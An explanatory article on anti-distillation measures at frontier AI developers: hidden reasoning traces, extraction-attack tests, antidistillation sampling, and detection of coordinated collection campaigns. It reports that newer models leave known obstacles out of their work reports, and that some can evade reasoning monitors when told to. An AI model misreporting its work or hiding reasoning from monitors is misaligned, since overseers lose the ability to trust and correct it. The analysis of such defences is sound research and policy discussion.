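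None of these versions lists ordinary fine-tuning as restricted. Anthropic wrote in the revised Fable 5 card that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research, and it said much the same for Opus 5.5. The insurer can therefore ask any of these models to repair its fine-tuning script, although a classifier could flag the request by mistake. The status of very large-scale post-training is less clear. A company that runs reinforcement learning across thousands of chips needs distributed training infrastructure, which is on the list, even though it isn't pretraining anything. The limit seems to depend more on the kind of engineering than on what the finished model can do, so it could miss a small, cheap project to train a hacking model.

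Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) stresses the cybersecurity and biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. It is unclear from these figures whether the limit on frontier development has changed.

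It is also unclear whether OpenAI or Google screens requests for this kind of work. Both companies' contracts forbid customers to build competing models, but that is not evidence that a classifier enforces the ban. OpenAI would have a clear reason to use one, since it rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, but the response Mowshowitz described was closer monitoring of the model itself. If only Anthropic limits this work, a developer that Claude turns away can take the same request to a competitor's frontier model.

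## Hiding reasoning and screening outputs

Anthropic can limit help with model building because those requests have a recognisable subject. But someone collecting training data for distillation might ask about tax law, chemistry homework or a broken spreadsheet, and each request looks like any other customer's. Developers therefore also try to limit what a student model could learn from the replies. OpenAI concentrates on reasoning traces, and calls the ones it withholds from users "protected reasoning".

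### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose the insurer is in Auckland and asks a frontier model why its software files some emailed claims under the wrong day. The model answers, "Convert each email's time to local time before filing it." Its trace might read: "No claims are missing, so the software isn't losing any. Is it rounding the times? No, the errors are a whole day. All the misfiled emails arrived before noon. The server's clock is twelve hours behind Auckland, so in the morning it still shows yesterday's date."

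A student trained on the answer learns one fix and may suggest it when the cause is something else. The trace shows how to find a cause by checking whether anything is missing, trying an explanation, dropping it when it doesn't fit, and looking for what the bad cases have in common. Those steps also work on faults unrelated to clocks, including security flaws.

The training objective shows the same difference. Write x for the question, r for the trace and y for the answer. Fine-tuning on answers alone minimises

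L_answer = − log p(y | x)

while fine-tuning on the trace and the answer together minimises

L_trace = − log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

where p is the student's probability. With the first objective, the student has to get from the question to the answer in one jump, and nothing in the training data shows it how. With the second, each step follows from the one before. Once the student has written that the server's clock is twelve hours behind, the fix is nearly obvious. The student also learns to write out such steps when it meets a new question, which gives it more computation to spend on the problem.

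OpenAI's study found that reasoning traces gave a smaller and less consistent advantage after reinforcement learning. But traces are the part of the output a developer can most easily withhold while still selling useful answers.

### From the request to the reply

OpenAI starts with adversarial training of the model itself, exposing it to attempts to extract its reasoning and training it to recognise and refuse them, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. OKDIARIO reports that the model should still explain its work when a user has a legitimate reason to ask.

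That distinction is difficult to draw. If the insurer's engineer asks why the model ruled out missing claims, a good assistant should tell her. It can write a new explanation, but that may contain much of the same information as the trace. Training the model to refuse too readily would make it less helpful, but explaining everything in full would give a student model much of what the trace contains.

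Input classifiers check requests separately from the model, so they may block an attempt that would fool it. They face the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms as Anthropic's classifiers for model building. For example, a student asking for every step of a calculation can use nearly the same words as someone collecting reasoning traces.

If the request passes, the user gets a summary of the reasoning instead of the trace. The insurer might read that the model compared the misfiled emails and found a time-zone error, but not that it rejected an explanation about rounding. A more detailed summary would help the insurer check the work, but it would also be better training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) lists this pressure to summarise reasoning and restrict what users see among the downsides of distillation.

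Output classifiers then check the reply for leaked reasoning. They also check tool calls, the instructions a model sends to other programs. An agent working for the insurer might call a search tool with the words "claims received 3 March". The customer's own software often runs the tool, so the customer can see those words even though they never appear in the final answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's classifiers scan this text before it reaches the customer.

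Many services stream a reply to the user while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that raises an alarm at the end of a paragraph is too late if the user has already read it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI added checks that can hold back streamed text that might expose reasoning. Holding text back makes the service a little slower, and a false alarm interrupts an honest user's answer. Because OpenAI has the hidden trace, it could compare the reply directly with the trace instead of guessing what leaked reasoning looks like.

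The last layer is a set of rules in the API. A model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning, or it would have to start again at every step. OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of that reasoning, which the software can't read but sends back with the next request. This way, OpenAI doesn't have to store the reasoning.

OpenAI ties the encrypted reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards all the reasoning after it. The API also restricts the reuse of reasoning across conversations and organisations, and older models with weaker protections can't read reasoning from the new ones.

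The rule about edits has a drawback for honest developers. Say the insurer's engineer notices on step 30 of a task that her second message gave the wrong month. If she edits that message, the model loses its reasoning from every later step and may have to redo some of it, which takes more time and tokens. She could avoid this by leaving the mistake in place and adding a correction at the end.

Anthropic has also introduced new classifiers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted on its platform then fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Anthropic also gave early evidence of a 90% to 99% fall in the data distillers collected. The two ranges are equivalent, so they may not be separate findings. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true fall could be smaller.

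IBTimes UK, citing anonymous sources, also reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. The companies had not confirmed this, and Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. If the report is right, Anthropic's classifiers protected Claude but did less to stop distillation overall, because a collector can use whichever frontier model has the weakest protection.

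### OpenAI's extraction test

OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models try to recover protected reasoning, changing their approach according to the replies they received. The models had only the access an ordinary customer would have. One attack targeted reasoning from an earlier request, and another targeted reasoning from the current one. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards.

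| Reasoning the attack tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270-fold |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 25-fold |

This is a large improvement, and testing with adaptive attackers makes it more convincing than a fixed list of prompts would. But the 270-fold figure exaggerates the gain. An attacker can choose the easier route, where the success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, about a 60-fold reduction.

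OpenAI designed and ran the attacks and decided what counted as a success. If the attacks resembled those it had used in training, the model would do better on the test than against new ones. Independent researchers have found weaknesses in how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protected hidden reasoning, and OpenAI confirmed the ones they reported to it, according to Tom's Hardware. Motivated people with enough time may find others that the test's six automated attackers missed.

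The test also changed the model and the safeguards together, so it can't show which layer had the most effect. A developer with limited money would want to know that before choosing whether to spend it on training, classifiers or API rules. The figures are for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is bringing some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, but a collector might prefer the older model until it is equally well protected. In September, OpenAI was also still working to extend the protections on its own service to copies of its models hosted by partners.

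A success rate of 0.9% sounds negligible, but a collector can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n attempts yield on average

expected traces = n × p

and the chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, a thousand attempts have an 86% chance of recovering at least one trace. A student model needs many examples, so this is a smaller problem for training data than it would be for a password, where one success is enough.

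OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests over two days in July. It did not say how many succeeded, but the test gives a rough idea of what the same effort would yield:

| Route | Traces from 16,000 attempts at the old rate | At the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier request | 8,640 | 32 |
| Current request | 3,664 | 144 |

CTF-Dojo's student model improved at hacking exercises after training on 486 sessions. At the old rate, when 54.0% of attempts yielded a trace, a collector would need 900 attempts to get 486 traces. At the new rate of 0.9%, it would need 54,000, which would take about a week at July's pace. A determined collector could therefore still assemble a small set of traces if nobody stopped it, though traces of ordinary work may be less useful than sessions chosen because they succeeded at hacking.

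The cost per trace also rises. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so an attempt that uses 5,000 tokens would cost 20 cents. Each recovered trace would then cost 37 cents at a success rate of 54.0% and about $22 at 0.9%. Ten thousand traces would cost about $222,000 instead of $3,700, which a company that trains large models can afford. The new safeguards probably help most by making extraction easier to notice, because the company would have to make 1.1 million attempts, nearly all of them failures, and each failure gives OpenAI another chance to spot the pattern and close the accounts.

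These calculations treat each attack in the test as one attempt and assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. Neither assumption is quite realistic. An adaptive attack may take several messages, which would make extraction slower and more expensive than calculated. But one method could work much better than the average. If five of the attacking models never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would still be 0.2%. A collector who found a reliable method would repeat it thousands of times, and the amount extracted would then depend on how quickly OpenAI noticed.

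Even perfect protection against extraction would not stop a student model from learning from the ordinary outputs that every customer receives, so a low extraction rate does not imply a low rate of transfer.

### Text that teaches less

Hiding a trace gives no protection once somebody has recovered it. Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, a defence that would still work after that. It changes the teacher model's wording so that the text stays useful to a reader but makes poor training data.

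Antidistillation sampling is possible because a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and several choices are usually acceptable. The method makes the model more likely to pick tokens that would harm a student model trained on the output.

The developer doesn't know who will train on the text, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in for the student. It measures the proxy's error ℓ on some set of problems, such as school mathematics. It then works out g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters would increase that error fastest, and makes a second copy of the proxy with its parameters moved slightly that way. The second copy is a little worse at mathematics. For each possible next token t, the developer compares the two copies:

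Δ(t) = [log p(t; θ_P + εg) − log p(t; θ_P)] / ε

Here θ_P stands for the proxy's parameters and ε is a very small number. Δ is positive when the worse copy finds the token more probable than the original does. Training a student on such a token should push it slightly towards the worse copy. The teacher then chooses token t with a probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(t) / τ + λΔ(t) )

where p_T is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the effect. At λ = 0, the teacher writes normally.

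Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. The first has a Δ of 0 and the other two have a Δ of 5. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the new probabilities are about 48%, 51% and 1%. The second token, also a good choice, is now slightly more likely than the first, and the bad token is still very unlikely. Each change is small, but the changes can add up over the thousands of tokens in a long trace.

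The calculation takes fairly little compute. The developer computes g once and then runs two copies of the proxy for each new token, which adds little if the proxy is much smaller than the teacher.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model of similar size as the student. The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because a real developer would rarely know the student's design. At one setting, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems in a mathematics test, while students trained on its traces did worse than they would have without that training. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on students, but the teacher then solved only 20% of the problems.

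The defence still lowers the quality of the teacher model's answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the student lost about 40% of its accuracy and the teacher lost 20%. Few customers would pay frontier prices for a model that had lost 20% of its accuracy. A developer could use the method only on accounts it suspects, but it would then be secretly giving some customers worse answers, much as Anthropic first planned to do with Fable 5.

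The developer can choose which ability ℓ measures, so it could in principle pick hacking and leave the rest of the text as instructive as before. This suits the cyber-risk argument well, and it would be a far narrower restriction than a ban on competing models. But Savani and colleagues tested only mathematics. Because debugging and hacking overlap, it might be hard to make the text less instructive about hacking without also making it less instructive about debugging.

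A more basic doubt is that the early tests assumed the student model's owner would train on the altered text in the ordinary way and then stop. Haghifam and co-authors reported in 2026 that students that adapt to the defence recover much more than those tests implied. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title. Its experiments combined reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters trained on traces from a larger Qwen model, with the alteration switched off or set to one of three strengths.

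It makes sense that reinforcement learning would undo much of the damage. The student learns some bad habits from the altered text, but reinforcement learning scores the student's own attempts, and habits that lead to wrong answers get low scores.

The defence may still have worked even if reinforcement learning later restores the student model's score. A fair test needs a comparison student trained with reinforcement learning alone, to show how much the altered traces contributed. Suppose a student scores 60 after training on normal traces, 36 after training on altered ones, and 57 once its owner follows the altered traces with reinforcement learning. If the comparison student scores 56, the altered traces contributed only one point, and nearly all of the improvement came from the owner's own computing power. If it scores 40, the traces contributed 17 points and the defence failed.

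The published experiments also use very small models and problems with answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning is harder to set up for long attacks on a defended network, so altered traces might do more lasting damage to models trained on them for that task. This is still a guess, and a developer would be unwise to rely on antidistillation sampling as its main protection against anyone able to run reinforcement learning.

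### What users lose

Hiding reasoning also keeps customers from checking what the model is doing. O'Shei, who works on AI and robotics, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to follow complex automated work. At OpenAI's price, 20,000 reasoning tokens cost 80 cents, and the customer can't tell whether the model did useful work or repeated itself. He concedes that a reasoning trace is not always reliable, but argues that it often gives the first sign of an agent going wrong, so hiding it can let a bad process run longer.

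OpenAI values reasoning traces for much the same reason. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers them a potentially richer source of warnings than a model's actions and final outputs alone. OpenAI calls preserving its ability to monitor them a core research goal. It still reads the reasoning of agents that work for its customers, who see a summary.

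GPT-6.2 makes this more of a problem. In the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found both new models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. Suppose the insurer's agent can't open 40 attachments, notes this in its reasoning, skips them and reports that it has filed the claims. An engineer would see the problem in the trace but not in the report, and the summary may not mention it either.

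She still has the record of tool interactions, which would show 40 failed attempts to open a file. For many purposes that record is better evidence than the trace, because it shows what the agent did, not just what it wrote about its plans. The insurer can also require a person to approve any command that deletes or sends data. But the record is long, and a bad decision appears in it only when the agent acts on that decision, while a trace might reveal the misunderstanding ten steps earlier.

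Traces may be losing value anyway. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade its monitors when researchers told them to, and GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI had seen no sign of GPT-6 Astra concealing its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Mowshowitz expects that monitoring traces has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most. That would weaken O'Shei's objection for an agent that is trying to hide something. It matters less for ordinary mistakes, which are far more common, such as the insurer's agent failing to mention the attachments.

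One argument for hiding reasoning traces concerns safety rather than distillation. A developer that shows traces to customers has a reason to train the model to keep them polite and tidy, and a model trained that way might stop writing down what a monitor needs to see. Hiding the traces reduces that pressure. This argument supports hiding them by default, but it is a weaker reason to refuse them to a business that asks for them to debug an agent.

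OpenAI's policy also raises the question of motive because it hides the reasoning behind a time-zone error as well as a security fix. Savani and colleagues are open about the commercial concern, listing the loss of intellectual property first among the harms of distillation and the loss of safeguards last, whereas OpenAI puts the safety risk first. A policy aimed only at cyber misuse could hide the reasoning for programming and security work and show the rest. Because debugging and hacking overlap, it would still hide the reasoning that people who run coding agents most want.

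OpenAI could offer traces to customers it has vetted, as it already does with advanced security features. This would help large companies most, and vetting can't show where the traces go afterwards. OpenAI could instead pass on its own monitor's warnings without the text that triggered them, so the insurer would learn that its agent had skipped some files. That would provide much of what O'Shei wants with little risk of distillation, but the insurer couldn't check the warnings or look for problems that OpenAI's monitor doesn't cover.

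## Detecting organised collection of training data

People can still collect a model's ordinary answers when its reasoning is hidden. To find customers who do this in bulk, a developer has to compare requests across many accounts over days or weeks.

### Why a single request shows so little

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a prompt much like ones that collectors had sent to Claude. It tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". An analyst might write the same prompt for ordinary work. Anthropic recognised the collection only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

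A short calculation shows how weak clues can add up. The odds that an account belongs to a collector are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each clue multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is among collectors than among other customers:

odds after = odds before × LR_1 × LR_2 × … × LR_n

Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a collector, and a certain prompt is 20 times as common among collectors as among other users. Seeing the prompt raises the probability that an account belongs to a collector from 0.01% to only 0.2%. If the account also shares a payment card with hundreds of others (50 times as common among collectors) and sends its requests in step with them (30 times as common), the odds rise to about 3 to 1, or 75%.

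The formula assumes that the clues are independent, but among honest businesses they often aren't. Suppose the insurer wants summaries of 50,000 old letters by Monday. Its engineers put the same prompt in front of every letter, split the work among ten accounts, pay with the company card and start all ten at midnight. This one harmless job produces high volume, a repeated template, a narrow subject, a shared card and coordinated timing. Multiplying the ratios would make the insurer look almost certainly guilty.

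Colin Shea-Blymyer and Kyle Miller, of the Georgetown research centre CSET, reviewed the published work on Chinese distillation for a poster at the DEF CON hacking conference. In *The Anatomy of a Chinese Knowledge Distillation Campaign*, they stress how hard it is for developers to tell a campaign from legitimate industrial use.

### Signs that appear across accounts

The content of the requests can help reveal organised collection. Anthropic looks for large volumes of requests concentrated in a few areas that are valuable for training. The insurer's 50,000 letters are all about insurance claims, which few model developers would want to train on. Fifty thousand requests to grade answers to programming problems against a list of criteria would look more suspicious, because a developer could use the grades as scores in reinforcement learning.

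Payment and traffic data can also reveal organised collection. Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns and synchronised traffic among accounts it linked to DeepSeek, which suggested that one large job was being split among them. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately and for cheap subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company would generate.

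Volume per account is not always a reliable sign of organised collection, because a campaign can spread its requests over many accounts. In one campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges (prompts and their replies) a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. OpenAI's July case involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, or about four each. Four requests from one user would not stand out, so OpenAI could detect the campaign only by recognising the same extraction pattern across users.

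These signs are most useful for detecting large operations. A collection the size of CTF-Dojo's 486 sessions might be too small to stand out, so the developer would depend more on its cyber safeguards. Detection across accounts is therefore better suited to protecting a business from a large competitor than to stopping a small group that wants a narrow hacking dataset.

### The disclosed campaigns

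Google and Anthropic both published cases in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini, and that Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge. Anthropic gave far more detail, and attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

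Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the report accuses seven Chinese laboratories and calls the Alibaba campaign the largest. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives the newer figures for Moonshot, and a Brazilian report, Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), gives those for DeepSeek.

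OpenAI disclosed its case on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw a little activity on 1 July, then the 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

| Developer and disclosure (2026) | Attributed to | Reported size | What the collectors sought |
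|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | – | Over 100,000 requests | – |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, rewritten political questions |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Agentic coding, tool use |
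| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Reasoning traces |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July | Reasoning traces, answers to customers' requests |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | Over 12 million exchanges in 14 days of July | Answers to customers' requests |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot (a "core cluster") | 16,000 requests in two days | Protected reasoning |

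The rows measure different things. OpenAI counted attempts to extract reasoning and said that not all of them necessarily succeeded. Anthropic counted exchanges, most of which presumably returned a usable answer. OpenAI's 16,000 requests therefore don't show that it had a smaller problem than Anthropic.

Coding and agentic work made up most of the volume of the February campaigns. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary business customer would probably have tested the new model first.

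Anthropic didn't include hacking among the skills it listed in February, and the three agencies don't list it for DeepSeek or Moonshot either. The link to cyber risk is coding, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the skills whose distillation could increase that risk. Anthropic went further in a June letter to American lawmakers about Alibaba, saying that such campaigns would help Chinese companies sooner reach the hacking ability of its own Claude Mythos Preview model (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

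OpenAI predicts that hacking skill can pass to other models through coding data. The disclosed campaigns don't test this prediction, but they do show that companies want large amounts of such data. If OpenAI is right, the collectors' intentions matter little. However, some of the collection had no obvious connection with hacking. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to train a model to steer conversations away from censored topics.

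### Requests from real customers

In some newer cases, the content of requests is less useful for detecting organised collection. Anthropic says Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi, Moonshot's model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, about six per account per day. Anthropic says Moonshot then trained on these exchanges, and it accuses DeepSeek of similar relaying.

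Requests written by real people look natural and can be about anything. A developer looking for a repeated template or a narrow subject may find neither, so it has to rely more on payment details, network records and links between accounts.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but Uren describes a grey market of resellers that supplies it to students, professors, programmers and hobbyists there, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers fund the discount by selling logs of their customers' requests and Claude's replies to model developers. The developers can then get training data without anyone sending requests for that purpose. Anthropic also alleges that SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought Claude transcripts from data vendors and trained on them.

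If a student in Shanghai uses Claude through a reseller to get help with an essay, her exchange may end up in a training set without her knowledge, and Anthropic may count it as part of a distillation campaign. In February, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The number of accounts in such a network is therefore a poor measure of how much data anyone collected for training.

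Investigators also have to read this traffic. In the relayed requests, Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database and a question about a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Moonshot's customers may not have known that an American company would see their questions. Investigators may also read an honest customer's confidential documents if its accounts look coordinated.

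### Attribution and denials

A shared prompt or payment card can show that one operator controls a group of accounts, but not who the operator is. Exame reports that a fixed prompt, written to extract Claude's reasoning, let Anthropic treat activity across 3,500 accounts as one coordinated effort. Linking that effort to Alibaba requires other evidence.

Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in all three of its attributions for the February campaigns. It cited matching network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same operators. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with the company's published product plans.

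Anthropic described a reasonable range of evidence but did not release the underlying records. Outsiders can't check how many of the 24,000 accounts Anthropic traced to a named employee, or how many it counted because they resembled the traced accounts.

OpenAI made a more limited claim and disclosed less. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a core cluster of the activity, but that it didn't know whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI also didn't say which models the operators targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

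OpenAI has good reason to keep some of this secret, because a precise list of the clues would help future collectors avoid leaving them. It could still let an independent reviewer examine the records in confidence and publish a judgement. Without such a review, readers have to take OpenAI's accusation against a competitor on trust.

Knowing who holds an account also doesn't show what they did with the answers. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified to the US Senate, was careful to say that the 16 million exchanges were ones Anthropic "judged to be" distillation attempts. The three agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to develop its own software. This would break Anthropic's rules on access, but a request to fix MiniMax's software isn't distillation unless MiniMax trains on the reply.

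Anthropic's two sets of figures for Alibaba are also hard to compare. Its June letter reported 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Its September report gave five times as many exchanges, from May to July, but only about a seventh as many accounts. The periods differ, and Anthropic may have grouped the accounts differently. The totals alone don't show how much the two counts overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

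The agencies' advisory offers some support from outside the companies, since it names six Chinese developers and says their campaigns began by late 2024. But the dates in its section on DeepSeek can't all be right. It says DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the error.

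The advisory's claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 is hard to assess for a similar reason. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June before Anthropic suspended it, and it returned on 1 July. Moonshot was already denying in July that it had made K3 by distillation, so it would have had little time to collect and use the data. However, post-training can use a small dataset, and Anthropic says that one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

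OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. In September, OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. This doesn't directly contradict Moonshot's denial, because the attempts may have failed or the results may not have been used to train K3.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations on 9 September, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In April the foreign ministry had called a similar White House claim "slander", as 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft* reports. The commerce ministry is right about the technique, which American developers use every day, but a general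 defence of distillation doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint about thousands of accounts opened under false pretences.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It supports American export controls on advanced chips, and it argued in its February post that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends significantly on distillation and so doesn't show that the controls have failed. Account records can't establish whether that is true, because they show only what the companies collected.

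### Closing accounts

OpenAI says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose considerably over the summer. OKDIARIO reports that when OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts. Closing them one by one would leave the operator with most of its access.

Collectors can return even after a developer bans their whole network. Just Security reports that new accounts appeared within hours to replace the ones Anthropic had banned. A high weekly total may therefore mean that OpenAI is catching more collectors, or that the same ones keep returning.

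The speed of detection matters more than the number of closures, because the amount an operator collects is roughly

exchanges collected = accounts × exchanges per account per day × days before closure

An account that sends 850 requests a day collects 25,500 exchanges if it lasts 30 days, but only 1,700 if the developer closes it after two days. The operator would then need 15 times as many accounts to gather the same amount. Each new account costs money and leaves more payment and network details for investigators to compare.

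Acting faster also means acting on weaker evidence. If a service had five million accounts, of which 20,000 belonged to collectors, a detector that caught 90% of the collectors and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 18,000 collectors and 4,980 honest customers. If the service closed every flagged account, more than a fifth of the closures would be mistakes. OpenAI's weekly figure does not show how many honest customers it includes.

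Developers can reduce these mistakes by checking customers before giving them access. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI improved its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring after the July campaign. Genuine start-ups have to prove more about themselves as a result, but that is a smaller burden than losing their accounts mid-project.

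The three agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, to make the data less valuable. A wrongly suspected customer wouldn't know about the change, which is the same drawback as with the hidden weakening that Anthropic apologised for in June. Closing the account would at least let the customer appeal. Large collectors might also notice the altered answers, since the agencies say these collectors already test the quality of their data.

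### Sharing warning signs

A developer sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own service. The agencies say Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across several developers, cloud platforms and resellers, and urge all these providers to compare what they see. If an operator runs 100 accounts at each of three developers, each developer has a third of the evidence. Once one identifies a prompt template or payment pattern, the others can search their own records for it.

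The developers also share warnings because a collector who loses access to one frontier model can switch to another, as IBTimes UK's sources say DeepSeek and Moonshot did.

Claw Times, citing a Bloomberg report of 6 April, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while the others declined to comment on the record. Anthropic had said in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

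OpenAI also passed its findings about the July campaign to the Forum, and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper by independent researchers, describes such weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers' attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged their report. Sharing details of a weakness like this is probably more useful than sharing a list of accounts, because a fix keeps working after the accounts are gone.

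When companies share indicators, their attributions become harder for outsiders to judge. If OpenAI and Anthropic each traced a campaign to Moonshot separately, their agreement would be good evidence. But if OpenAI began from indicators that Anthropic had supplied and labelled as Moonshot's, an early mistake could appear in both companies' reports. Neither company has published enough for a reader to tell how independent their findings are.

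Competition law also limits what developers exchange. The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* reports that the companies are unsure how much they may share under existing antitrust guidance and want the government to clarify it. Telling a competitor about a suspicious prompt template is fairly easy to defend. Agreeing to refuse a customer is riskier, especially if the customer is building a model that would compete with theirs. A start-up that one developer wrongly labels a collector could lose access to every leading closed model at once.

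## Telling ordinary post-training from capability building

A developer that finds an organised group of accounts may still not know what kind of model the answers will help build. Most companies that train models are adapting abilities a model already has. An insurer, for example, might want a model to answer claim letters in its own style. Capability building is training meant to give a model substantial new abilities. Anthropic says its limits should rarely affect ordinary AI development, so its classifiers have to distinguish adaptation from capability building using a few paragraphs of text, usually before any training begins.

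### Six requests

Suppose the insurer's engineer asks a frontier model to write a preference-training loop. She has pairs of replies to the same letter, one that her colleagues preferred and one that they rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

L = − log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p_0(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p_0(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here x is the letter, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training assigns the probabilities p, and a frozen copy from before training assigns p_0. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

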